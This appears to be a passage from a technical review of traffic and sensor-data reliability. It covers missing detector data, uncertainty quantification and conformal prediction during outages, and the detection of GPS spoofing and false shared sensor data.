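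Researchers trained four forecasting models on complete data from 307 detectors, then set the readings from some detectors to zero for the whole test. Speeds in that dataset average 63 mph with a standard deviation of 8, so a zero is nearly eight standard deviations below average and lower than the dataset's minimum of 3 mph.

When 10% of detectors were reporting zero, the error of D2STGNN, the most accurate model on complete data, rose from 0.159 to 0.666 standard deviations, averaged over speed, flow and occupancy. The error of Mamba4Traffic, which was almost as accurate on complete data, rose only from 0.167 to 0.320. Hamad and colleagues considered a model useful up to an error equivalent to an average of 10%. D2STGNN exceeded that threshold when about 4% of detectors had failed, and Mamba4Traffic when about 11% had. On a second California dataset, the corresponding failure rates were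 about 11% and 16%. An agency that expects a tenth of its detectors to be down should therefore not choose a model by its accuracy on complete data.

Hamad and colleagues did not compare zeros with other ways of filling the gaps, but a rough calculation suggests that the zeros caused most of the added error. If D2STGNN had predicted the long-run average at every failed detector, its error there would have been at most about 1. If its accuracy elsewhere had stayed the same, its overall error would have been no more than 0.9 × 0.159 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.24.

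Deleting every suspicious zero can also remove correct data. Utah's screening discards a record if one of speed, flow and occupancy is zero and the others are not. This catches many faults. But when a queue stands still over a detector for five minutes, occupancy is close to 100% and flow is zero, so the rule would discard a correct record of a blocked road, and the congestion itself would cause the gap in the data.

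Zeros in event data are ambiguous as well. The CATT Laboratory at the University of Maryland, which analyses congestion across the United States, compares the number of incidents and work zones in its feeds with the usual daily number. If the number drops to zero for a long time, the laboratory alerts staff that the feed may have failed.

### Scoring models against filled values

Filled values can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a test has 80 measured speeds and 20 that the software filled in with a straight line. If a forecast is off by an average of 5 mph on the measured speeds but only 1 mph on the smooth filled ones, its overall average error is 4.2 mph. That is lower than 5 mph only because the forecast resembles the straight line used to fill the gap.

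Researchers usually avoid this problem by leaving filled values out of the score. *Vision-LLMs for Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (2025), which forecasts traffic on mobile phone networks, trains its model on filled data but computes errors only where an original observation exists. *Sequential auditing of connected forecast errors under partial observations* (2026) treats zero speeds in Los Angeles data as missing and never uses a filled value as the truth.

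This makes the score honest about the times when the detector was working. It still says nothing about the flooded mornings when the detector was down, so a model can score well and be wrong on exactly those mornings. Checking them takes an independent source, such as a camera or GPS data. (*When Sensors Fail* (2026) deals with the related problem of auditing interval coverage when sensor records are incomplete.)

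### Roads with no detector

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Metropolis-Scale Resilient and Trustworthy Traffic Flow Inference Using Multi-Source Data*, estimated traffic volumes across Madrid for August 2024. Their model combined counts from fixed detectors with road attributes and GPS data from the navigation company TomTom, which covered roughly 2 to 10% of vehicles. To test the model, they hid 1,422 of the 2,371 detectors and estimated their counts from the other 949. They repeated this with five random selections.

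At the hidden detectors, the model's estimates were off by an average of 26 vehicles, compared with an average count of about 98. Its 95% intervals contained the true count 93% of the time, but they were 121 vehicles wide on average. An interval for an average road might run from about 40 to 160, which can be enough to rule out an extreme value but not to tell a fairly quiet road from a busy one. For forecasts at detectors that were still working, the average error was 16 vehicles and the intervals were 83 vehicles wide.

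Wider intervals do not guarantee better coverage. A competing model, UIGNN, produced intervals 137 vehicles wide at the hidden detectors, but they contained only 87% of the true counts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that UIGNN's estimates were biased, and even a wide interval can miss the true count if it is built around a wrong estimate.

GPS data greatly improved the estimates. In one test, removing the counts of GPS-equipped vehicles raised the error at hidden detectors from 25.4 to 35.2, while removing their speeds raised it only to 26.0. Detectors at 10% of the sites with GPS data gave better results than detectors at 90% of the sites without it. When Zhou and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to place new detectors where its estimates were least certain, they needed about 400 to reach a given accuracy, compared with about 700 when they chose sites at random.

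The test's main weakness is that it used only roads with detectors. Cities seldom place detectors at random, so the other 23,795 segments may be smaller or quieter. The 93% coverage applies to roads like those with detectors, and it comes from one city in one month.

Yao and Graham (2025), in *Interval Prediction of Annual Average Daily Traffic on Local Roads*, studied minor roads, which make up about 87% of road length in England and Wales but rarely have detectors. They used counts from 2,247 of these roads and 888 variables describing the roads and their surroundings, such as nearby population and businesses. Their method, a quantile random forest, builds many decision trees that sort roads into groups with similar attributes. To predict a range for a new road, it takes a low and a high percentile of the counts in the groups the road falls into.

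The intervals contained 88.2% of the true values, against a target of 85%, but on average an interval's width was 5.5 times its middle estimate. For a road with an estimate of 1,000 vehicles a day, that could mean a range from 300 to 5,800. A few extreme roads raise this average, and the intervals tended to be widest relative to the estimate on quiet rural roads.

Whether such a range is too wide depends on the decision. Yao and Graham converted their ranges into travel times on an illustrative 10-mile road that takes 15 minutes to drive when empty. Going from the low to the high estimate added at most a minute and a half for 275 of the 450 test ranges, but at least doubled the travel time for 85. A temporary counter would be most useful on the roads with those 85 ranges.

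Utah fills the gaps between its detectors with speeds from probe vehicles, which report their positions by GPS and made up about 2% of traffic. Its researchers tested several machine-learning models on 2.5 miles of Interstate 215 in Salt Lake City, using two weeks of data from January 2019. They trained the models on data from stations upstream and downstream and checked the estimates at a station between them. Every model's flow estimates were off by more than 50% on average without probe data, while the worst model with probe data was off by 35%. The benefit for speed estimates is less clear, because the average error was above 2.6% for every model without probe data and up to 3.0% with it, so the results may overlap.

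Where there were no probe data either, the researchers used a traffic-flow model to estimate the missing values from neighbouring detectors, and this worked nearly as well. But the test covered only two and a half miles of one motorway, which is weak evidence for a statewide map. The National Academies warn that a model that performs well in one place may work only at nearby locations, and that agencies need to keep retraining models as the data age.

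Even simple conversions can make estimates look like measurements. The CATT Laboratory needs traffic volumes every 15 minutes to calculate delays, but some agencies supply only hourly counts, so it divides these by four. If 1,200 vehicles pass in an hour, each 15-minute period is assigned 300, even if 450 passed in the first. Where only an annual average is available, the laboratory adds 10% for a Friday or subtracts 20% for a Sunday and then applies a standard hourly profile. These estimates are reasonable for comparing the causes of congestion over months, but not for deciding whether to open a diversion now.

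## How does a model state its uncertainty, and does the statement hold when data are poor?

A forecasting model can output a range, such as 42 to 58 mph, instead of a single speed. The range is also an estimate, and it can be wrong even when the central forecast is good. Some methods estimate its width from how far past outcomes fell from the forecasts. Others base it on how much the forecasts from several versions of a model differ. Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to correct the width, which works well while new cases resemble the recorded ones. During a long sensor outage they may not, and the outage often also removes the readings that would show the ranges had become too narrow.

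### Learning the scatter

A network with predicted variance has two outputs, a forecast μ and a variance σ². For each training example with true value y, training tries to reduce

loss = log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

If the forecast is 6 mph off, a stated standard deviation of 2 mph gives a loss of 10.4, one of 20 mph gives 6.1, and one of 6 mph gives 4.6. Stating too little or too much uncertainty raises the loss, so the network learns to output the typical size of its errors in each kind of situation, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. The formula assumes a symmetric bell curve, which fits traffic poorly because free-flowing traffic can slow by 40 mph in a few minutes but can't speed up by that much.

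Quantile regression learns percentiles directly, without assuming a bell curve. To learn the 95th percentile of speed, training uses the pinball loss, which gives a penalty of 0.95 for every mph the true speed is above the output and 0.05 for every mph it is below. The two penalties balance when 5% of speeds are above the output. The 5th and 95th percentiles together make a 90% prediction interval, which can extend further below the median than above it. The learned percentiles can cross, so that the 75th, for example, is below the 50th. To prevent this, Long, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control*, sorted theirs into ascending order.

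Neither method measures epistemic uncertainty. If the training data contain no floods, neither loss determines how wide the range should be on a flooded morning. The same problem arises when software fills in a missing reading and the model's input does not mark it as filled in.

### Disagreement between models

To build a deep ensemble, an engineer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting values. Where the data settle the answer, the networks should agree. Elsewhere they may differ, and the spread of their forecasts serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If each network also predicts a variance, the total is

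total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the forecasts

Suppose five networks forecast 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56 mph, each with a standard deviation of 4 mph. The average predicted variance is 16 and the variance of the forecasts is 18, so the total variance is 34 and the combined standard deviation is 5.8 mph.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty using only one trained network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this when the network is in use, runs the same input through it perhaps 20 times, and measures the spread of the answers. Part of that spread comes from the dropout rate, which engineers often choose rather than estimate from the data.

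Test results conflict on whether ensembles or dropout is better. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), ensembles classified images more accurately than dropout and were better calibrated, on both clean and badly corrupted images. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), dropout did better for networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. An ensemble of ten networks reached less than half the coverage it should have, while dropout reached full coverage with a tenth of the training. That test varied only two design features, so the problem may have been too simple for the ten networks to differ.

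*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Under a strong distribution shift, a five-network ensemble's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.83 with the errors. Under milder shifts the correlation was only about 0.04, apparently because the networks had all learned nearly the same function. Dropout's correlation stayed between 0.21 and 0.45 throughout. An ensemble may therefore react to a drastic change but miss a moderate one. Networks trained on the same data can also share an error, as the two position calculations on the Royal Majesty did.

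### Evidential networks

An evidential network is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty in a single run of one network. For a question with several possible answers, it gives each one a number that works like a count of past observations. Outputs of 9, 2 and 1 for free-flowing, slow and blocked traffic give "free-flowing" a probability of 9/12, or 75%. Outputs of 90, 20 and 10 give the same 75% but imply ten times as much evidence. The total should be low for unfamiliar data.

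Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what many of these networks learn. In the usual set-up, the ideal output for an answer with true probability p is 1 + ν·p, where ν is a number the engineer sets before training. With three possible answers and ν = 10, the outputs add up to 13 whether the network has seen a thousand examples or a billion. The epistemic uncertainty calculated from these outputs therefore does not shrink as data accumulate, although it should.

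Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, likewise conclude that the measure is relative. It may rank one input as less familiar than another, but its size has no fixed meaning. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), 90% intervals from an evidential network contained only 41 to 81% of the true values on one group of datasets. The method still has uses. Shen and colleagues regard such networks as detectors of unfamiliar data, and *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses one as a practical approximation while accepting the theoretical criticism. A traffic centre could reasonably use the output to flag unusual inputs, but not as a probability.

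### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can correct the ranges from any of these models, or add a range to a model that has none. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Use the model to forecast a separate part, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the n errors. For a target coverage of 1 − α, take the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
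4. Add this error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the interval.

Suppose the calibration set gives 19 errors, and the three largest are 8.0, 9.5 and 14.0 mph. For a 90% target the rank is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the interval extends 9.5 mph, the 18th smallest error, on either side of the forecast. A forecast of 52 mph gets an interval of 42.5 to 61.5 mph.

The new forecast will also have an error, which makes 20 in all. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the true speed when that rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its errors don't follow a bell curve, although a bad model will have wide intervals.

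Small calibration sets cause two problems. First, with fewer than nine errors, the rank required for a 90% target is higher than the number of errors, so the method cannot give a finite interval. Second, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the coverage of a particular system varies around it. The standard deviation of that coverage is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 errors and about 1 point with 1,000.

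The basic method gives every forecast an interval of the same width. A common refinement divides each calibration error by the model's standard deviation for that forecast before sorting, then multiplies the chosen value by the standard deviation of each new forecast. If the chosen value is 1.9, a forecast with a standard deviation of 3 mph gets a margin of 5.7 mph, and one with a standard deviation of 8 mph gets 15.2 mph. Conformalized quantile regression instead starts from learned percentiles and moves both ends of the interval outwards or inwards by the same calibrated amount.

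### Highway forecasts before and after calibration

*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) describes a network that uses three seconds of drone recordings of German motorways to predict each vehicle's movements over the next five seconds. The network outputs a mean and a variance for acceleration and rate of turn. The software draws random values from these distributions and runs each through equations of motion to produce a region where the vehicle is likely to be. Chugh and Dorn added epistemic uncertainty with either dropout or an ensemble of five networks. They then calibrated the regions on 685 scenes and tested them on 2,747 others, with a target coverage of 95%.

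| | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before calibration | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Coverage after calibration | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Average width before | 2.24 m | 1.57 m |
| Average width after | 2.61 m | 2.11 m |

Disagreement between networks was a poor measure of uncertainty on its own. Without predicted variances, an ensemble of five networks with the same design covered only 25% of the true positions, and one with slightly different designs covered 42%.

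Coverage rose considerably with surprisingly little increase in average width, probably because Chugh and Dorn calibrated each moment of the forecast separately. One second ahead, the errors are only a few centimetres, so even a large proportional increase in width there adds little to the average. The pre-calibration coverage figures of 62 and 67.5% need some caution, because they are hard to reconcile with Chugh and Dorn's statement that raw coverage was above the stated level at most confidence levels and close to it near the target.

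Calibration multiplied all the regions at a given moment by the same factor, so it could not help the model distinguish hard cases from easy ones. The correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was only about 0.33. The test also used clean recordings, and the calibration and test scenes came from the same collection, so it shows the method working under favourable conditions.

### Why average coverage promises nothing about an outage

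The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to occur in any order. Traffic data often violate this assumption. A forecast that is 10 mph too high at 8:00 will probably also be too high at 8:05, and a calibration set from July does not represent traffic in snow.

Even if exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage over all cases. If outages affect 2% of forecasts, the intervals could miss every time during an outage and overall coverage could still be 90%. Calibration can't remove this problem entirely. *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites proofs that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every possible input without giving uselessly wide intervals.

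Filling the gaps does not help either. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that split conformal prediction keeps its average coverage on filled-in data, whatever caused the gaps and for almost any filling method. But in their simulations, coverage fell far below the target when the most informative input was missing. As in the earlier junction example, the cause is that a single margin calibrated mostly on normal days is too narrow when an important input is missing. In that example, losing the upstream reading should have raised the standard deviation from 4 mph to about 7.5 mph and almost doubled the width of the interval.

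### Coverage during real outages

In *When Sensors Fail*, Huang and Chang measured this effect in real sensor records. They trained a recurrent network on traffic speeds from Los Angeles (METR-LA) and on two air-quality datasets (AQI-36 and AQI-437). The network forecast the next 12 readings with a standard deviation for each, and they used split conformal prediction to scale the intervals to a 90% coverage target. They then grouped the forecasts by how long the sensor had already gone without a reading. They defined a long outage as more than 12 missing readings in a row, which is over an hour in METR-LA.

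| Data | Overall coverage | Coverage in long outages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic speeds, METR-LA | 89.3% | 86.4% | 2.9 points |
| Air quality, AQI-36 | 91.8% | 57.5% | 34.3 points |
| Air quality, AQI-437 | 91.9% | 79.3% | 12.6 points |

On AQI-36, overall coverage was above the target, but during long outages little more than half the intervals contained the true value. The two air-quality datasets share stations, so their results are not independent evidence.

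The seemingly reassuring METR-LA result is based on only 7.6% of the forecasts made during long outages (123,099 of 1,618,824). Scoring a forecast requires the later reading it predicted, and a detector that has been down for an hour is often still down when that reading is due. Huang and Chang did not accept filled-in values as the truth, so they could not score the rest.

The true coverage depends on the other 92.4% of intervals, which could not be scored. Coverage would be about 0.07 (0.076 × 0.864) if all of them missed the true speed, and about 0.99 (0.07 + 0.924) if all of them contained it. More data would narrow this range only if a larger share of the forecasts could be scored. Both extremes are implausible, but coverage could still be poor. It would be about 0.60 in METR-LA's long outages if the unscored intervals did as badly as the scored ones on AQI-36. The scored forecasts also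 represent the ends of outages better than the middles, because in each case the detector had recovered by the time the reading was due.

Huang and Chang also ran a stricter statistical test that remains valid no matter how often an operator checks the results or how closely the errors of different sensors are related. It puts bounds on two expected counts, the number of forecasts that could be scored and the number whose intervals contained the true value. If the bounds were 80 to 110 for the first count and 60 to 100 for the second, coverage could be anywhere from 55% (60/110) to 100%.

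This test was run 30 times, on five datasets with three outage lengths and two target levels. In 26 cases it could not show whether coverage was adequate or too low, and in the other four there was nothing to score. These results give no reason to trust such intervals. The shortfall on AQI-36 is still a good reason to suspect them, but it is not a reliable estimate of how badly they would perform in future outages.

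### Repairs and the data they need

The simplest fix for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. With two possible answers, dividing by 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so a stated 90% becomes 75%. The engineer picks the number that gives the best fit on past cases with known outcomes. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises earlier research in which temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but less well under distribution shift, where ensembles did better. It also distinguishes a corrupted input from one that contains less information about the answer. An outage removes information, so even a perfect model should become less certain, but a single number chosen on normal days can't produce that change.

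Group-wise calibration sets a separate threshold for each group of cases. Rafe and Das tested it on seven models that predict a driver's injury level, on a five-level scale, from 4 million Texas crash records. Each model's answer is a set of possible levels, and it covers a driver if the set includes the true level. With one threshold for everyone, a model built from many small decision trees covered 90% of all drivers but only 37% of those not wearing a seat belt. This model was an extreme case because its training gave rare severe injuries extra weight, and the other six covered 82 to 90% of unbelted drivers. Separate thresholds for four groups of drivers brought coverage close to 90% in every group. They showed the first model's uncertainty about unbelted drivers but did not reduce it. Its answers for those drivers grew from an average of 2.6 injury levels to 4.6 out of five, which is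 nearly useless.

For sensor data, the groups could be defined by the length of an outage or by which sensors are working. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, built a fusion network in which a missing sensor contributes only uncommitted evidence, in Dempster-Shafer terms, and calibrated it separately for each combination of sensors. The network kept its target coverage for every combination in tests with up to four kinds of data. The number of combinations rises from seven with three sensors to 1,023 with ten, and each combination needs its own cases with known outcomes, but those outcomes are missing during a detector outage.

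Using an uncertainty margin calibrated elsewhere is risky. When Rafe and Das applied one statewide threshold for the same tree-based model to 54 counties that it had not been calibrated on, median county coverage was only 66%. Coverage held up much better in later years. With separate thresholds for the four groups, it was still between 89 and 91% two years on.

An easier way to get calibration cases is to create artificial outages. Zaffran and colleagues hide the same inputs in the calibration data that are missing from the new case, then recalculate the errors, so every complete record can stand in for an outage. Their proof requires gaps to occur independently of the data. If a detector fails in floods, hiding its readings on dry days only shows how large the errors are on dry days without that detector. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) corrects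 for this by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the conditions in which gaps occur. This requires a good estimate of how those conditions differ from the ones in the calibration data. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) avoids filling in missing inputs. Its guarantee is exact for patterns of missing data that occur in the calibration set but only approximate for new ones.

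Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the intervals while the system is running. After each outcome, it changes the permitted miss rate α_t:

new α_t = old α_t + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the size of the adjustment, and "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Because α_t can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the long-run miss rate must approach α, however the traffic changes. After 10,000 forecasts, average coverage must be within about one percentage point of the target. Because this is an average, a system can still make up for misses during outages with overly wide intervals at other times.

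Feedback also arrives late. If the software forecasts an hour ahead every five minutes, it learns the outcome 12 forecasts later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that the adjustments then split into 12 separate sequences, each with a twelfth of the feedback. The same worst-case guarantee therefore takes about 12 times as many forecasts. In some of their simulations, the delay relative to how long errors persist mattered most. If a queue stops affecting the errors within 20 minutes, feedback after an hour is of little use.

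An outage stops the feedback, so α_t stays at its last value. The result is worse if the software scores its forecasts against filled-in values, because forecasts tend to resemble those values and nearly every interval counts as a hit. Sixty false hits in five hours would raise α_t from 0.10 to 0.16, narrowing the intervals while the detector was down.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, designed a method for systems that never learn how their own predictions turned out. At random moments, the system obtains the true answer instead of making a prediction. Over a million rounds, it would do this about 1% of the time. A control room could adapt the idea by having staff check a camera at random times during an outage. The times have to be random because checking only when something looks wrong would distort the record. Skalse and colleagues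 tested the method on classification tasks, so its value for traffic forecasts is unproven.

### How to test an uncertainty estimate

Coverage should be checked separately for each data condition that matters, such as all sensors working, one detector down for an hour, or heavy rain. Long and colleagues' 90% intervals for traffic demand had 90.7% coverage overall but 75.7% when demand turned out to be high. Each condition also needs enough cases. If true coverage is 90%, a test with 50 independent forecasts will typically show coverage between 82% and 98%. Fifty forecasts from a single outage provide much less evidence because their errors are related.

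Interval width shows how imprecise the forecasts had to be to reach their coverage, and whether the model responds to missing data. If the intervals stay the same width when an important detector is disconnected, the model is almost certainly not accounting for the loss. An operator cannot see this from the forecast alone, and a narrow range may encourage overreliance.

Proper scoring rules combine calibration and usefulness in one number. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual estimate of the probability. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the true chance of a queue is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 10% or 50% gives 0.25.

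The Brier score also distinguishes between forecasts that are equally well calibrated. The earlier model gives a 10% chance of a queue every morning. Another might give 70% on a tenth of mornings and about 3% on the rest, with both figures correct. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.05.

Adding the pinball losses of an interval's two ends gives a proper score, where lower is better. For a 90% interval, the score is 0.05 times the width, plus the distance by which the true value falls outside. If the true speed is 50 mph, an interval of 42 to 58 mph scores 0.8 and one of 34 to 66 scores 1.6. If the true speed is 30, the narrow interval scores 12.8 and the wide one 5.6. Because outages are rare, the narrow interval could still have the better average score over a year, so these scores need to be split by data condition as well.

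The main obstacle is still that the true values of missing readings are unknown. Huang and Chang suggest hiding readings from working sensors so that the model's estimates can be scored against the real values. They also suggest comparing one long gap with the same number of missing readings scattered through the data. An agency can do this with its existing records before it puts a model into service. The test shows how the model handles missing data, but an agency still needs an independent source that keeps working, such as toll records, to find out how traffic behaves when a flood or a crash causes the loss.

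## How can deliberately false data be detected?

Someone who falsifies data can study the software that receives it and choose values that pass its checks. The false readings can agree with each other, carry a small stated error and begin just as a ship enters a narrow channel. Tests for accidental faults, such as those caused by floods, dirty lenses or broken cables, can miss these readings because they mostly check for values that jump about, contradict the latest estimate or stop.

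In the earlier example, the expected gap between the tracking filter's prediction and a radar reading was about 25 metres, and the filter moved its estimate 36% of the way towards the reading. With a gate of three standard deviations, it would reject any reading more than 75 metres from the prediction. Suppose an attacker can guess the prediction and always places the false reading 70 metres ahead of it. The filter accepts every reading, and each one moves the estimate about 25 metres further from the truth. If the gain and the gate stay the same, the error is about 250 metres after ten readings, yet the filter reports no more uncertainty than it would with genuine readings.

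Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, consider the same problem in a city where vehicles and roadside sensors share their tracks. Ordinary tracking software discards false objects that move implausibly, so an attacker who wants to cause a false collision warning has to invent a car that moves like a real one.

### Broadcasts without proof of the sender

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel more than 20,000 kilometres and are very weak on arrival, so a transmitter on the ground or on a ship can easily overpower them. Jamming blocks a signal, usually with noise on the same frequency. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver processes as real, which makes it calculate a wrong position or time. Ordinary civil GPS signals contain nothing that proves a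 satellite sent them.

Aircraft broadcast their identity and position through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), and ships do so through AIS (Automatic Identification System). Both systems were designed to let any receiver read any message, and neither includes authentication, a check that a message comes from the sender it names. When a position is false, someone may therefore be transmitting messages for a ship that is not there, or a real ship may be unintentionally broadcasting a wrong position from its own receiver.

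The second kind appeared off the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, reports that ships falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking company MarineTraffic noticed that the tracks did not match the ships' reported headings or the movements of other vessels. A ship's heading normally comes from its compass, which false satellite signals do not affect. Someone who invented the whole message could also have included a matching heading.

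### How common is interference?

The airline association IATA (2026) found that reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of GPS spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025. It did not publish the underlying numbers, and part of the rise may come from crews reporting more often. Governments in the Baltic region counted nearly 123,000 affected flights in the first four months of 2025, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. In April, interference affected 27.4% of flights there.

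At sea, the highest figures for disruption to satellite navigation come from the war that began around the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026. In March, near the peak, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which warns merchant ships of threats, counted more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, affecting several hundred vessels. In April JMIC (2026) described the interference as localized and sporadic, and in August UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) put reports below their March level. JMIC (2026) was still warning of interference in the strait in late September.

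Spoofing can also damage crews' trust in their instruments. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, describes ground-proximity systems that give "pull up" warnings when the aircraft is at a safe height, and maps on which the aircraft's position shifts by miles. Pilots sometimes switch off the terrain alarm to silence it, so they would not hear a real warning either. The president of the international pilots' federation fears that crews will get used to false warnings and stop trusting the system.

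### Twenty minutes over the Netherlands

On the evening of 9 November 2026, dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and neighbouring areas lost reliable satellite navigation. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports about fifty. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) cites an analysis of tracking data over a wider area, which found about eighty and placed the interference between 18:08 and 18:27.

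Seven of the aircraft were approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport on routes that depend on satellite navigation. One KLM crew reported that both of its GPS systems had failed. Controllers gave the crews extra guidance, and all seven aircraft landed safely. But Up in the Sky's *KLM-piloot meldt gps-storing tijdens nadering Schiphol* (2026) adds that Dutch air traffic control did not know about all the reports from aircraft elsewhere on their routes.

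Dutch air traffic control considers jamming the likely cause. The tracking data point to a transmitter near sea level, roughly 150 to 200 kilometres north of the island of Texel. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, but nobody has shown that the signal came from any of them.

### Checks on a satellite position

A receiver can check whether its satellites agree with each other. The distance it measures to satellite i is

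ρᵢ = dᵢ(x) + b + noise

where dᵢ(x) is the true distance from that satellite to the receiver's position x, and b is the error of the receiver's clock, expressed as a distance. Position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and four satellites are enough to solve for them. A fifth provides a check. If one satellite's distance is 500 metres too long, usually no position fits all five. With six, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and see which omission makes the others agree.

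A satellite navigation receiver can detect one or two wrong signals by checking whether its measured distances to the satellites all fit a single position. This check fails if someone imitates all the satellites and calculates every distance for the same false position, because the distances are then consistent.

An aircraft can check its GPS position against its inertial sensors, which measure its own acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal. Their small errors add up, and a typical airliner's unit might drift by about a nautical mile an hour. A sudden five-mile jump in the GPS position is therefore obviously wrong, but a false position that moves away at half a mile an hour looks like normal drift. At that rate, a five-mile error would take ten hours to create, so even an imperfect check limits what a spoofer can do on a short flight. The protection disappears if the software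 keeps correcting the inertial position with GPS, because the false signal then shifts both positions and they still agree, as the two positions did on the Royal Majesty for the same reason.

Radar measures where an object is without relying on what it broadcasts. JMIC advises crews to check their GPS position against radar distances and visual bearings. If GPS puts the ship 2 nautical miles from a headland and the radar measures 3.5, something is wrong. The check only works if the crew identifies the headland correctly, and in the open sea there may be nothing to measure.

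Ground stations can also locate a transmitter from the times at which its signal arrives, as ASDE-X does at airports. Suppose two receivers stand 60 kilometres apart, and an aircraft broadcasts a position halfway between them. If that position is true, the message should reach both at once. If it reaches receiver A 100 microseconds earlier, the transmitter is 30 kilometres closer to A, because radio waves travel 300 metres per microsecond. A transmitter on the line between the two receivers would then be 15 kilometres from A. If it could be elsewhere, the time difference gives a curve of possible positions, and more receivers narrow it to a point. The method needs precise clocks, since an error of one microsecond shifts the result by hundreds of metres. Many receivers take their time from GPS, so jamming can disable this check as well.

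Signal authentication adds a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Europe's Galileo satellites now attach such codes to their navigation messages. The code shows who composed the message but not how long it took to arrive, so someone who records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it late can still create a false position. Authentication also does not prevent jamming. If aircraft signed their ADS-B messages, phantom aircraft would be much harder to create, but a real aircraft with a spoofed receiver would still sign the wrong position. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that authentication does not stop an insider either, because a compromised vehicle already has valid keys.

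### Trust scores for each source

Hallyburton and Pajic's system, MATE, is meant to detect network participants that send false data. Each vehicle or roadside sensor sends its tracks, its own position and the area it can currently see to a central computer, which predicts what each participant should have detected. If a vehicle reports a car that others with a clear view do not, or fails to report one in front of it, its trust score falls. MATE estimates the visible area from lidar data to avoid penalising a vehicle for missing a car hidden behind a lorry. It then gives distrusted participants less weight and flags or removes distrusted tracks.

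In a simulated city, this removed 94% of the extra tracking error that the attacks caused. MATE identified compromised participants with nearly 90% accuracy. These results are good, but the researchers chose both the simulator and the attacks.

Any score based on past behaviour is vulnerable to a source that sends correct data first and false data later. If the score is the share of a source's reports that were correct, a source with 1,000 correct reports can send ten false ones and still score 99%. MATE lets trust change between readings, much as a Kalman filter lets position change, so older correct reports should count for less. It still can't check reports about a place that only one participant can see.

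MATE rates a source by its agreement with the others, so, like other methods that do this, it may rate an honest participant as untrustworthy when most of the others share a false input.

### When most sources share one false input

In May 2025, hours of interference in the Strait of Hormuz affected ships' electronic charts, radar plotting aids, AIS and distress radios together. JMIC (2025) explained that all of them took position data from satellites. The equipment drew on GPS, Galileo and Russia's GLONASS, but these did not provide three independent checks. A majority vote among the displays on such a bridge could favour a wrong satellite position four to one over a correct bearing on a lighthouse.

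In *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic (2026) simulated honest sources with related errors, a milder problem than deliberately false data. A vehicle that detected objects with a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.60 on its own also received data from roadside sensors. When the sources were unrelated, fusion that assumed independence raised the score to 0.86. When they were strongly related, the same method reached only 0.62, while a method that accounted for the relationship reached 0.86.

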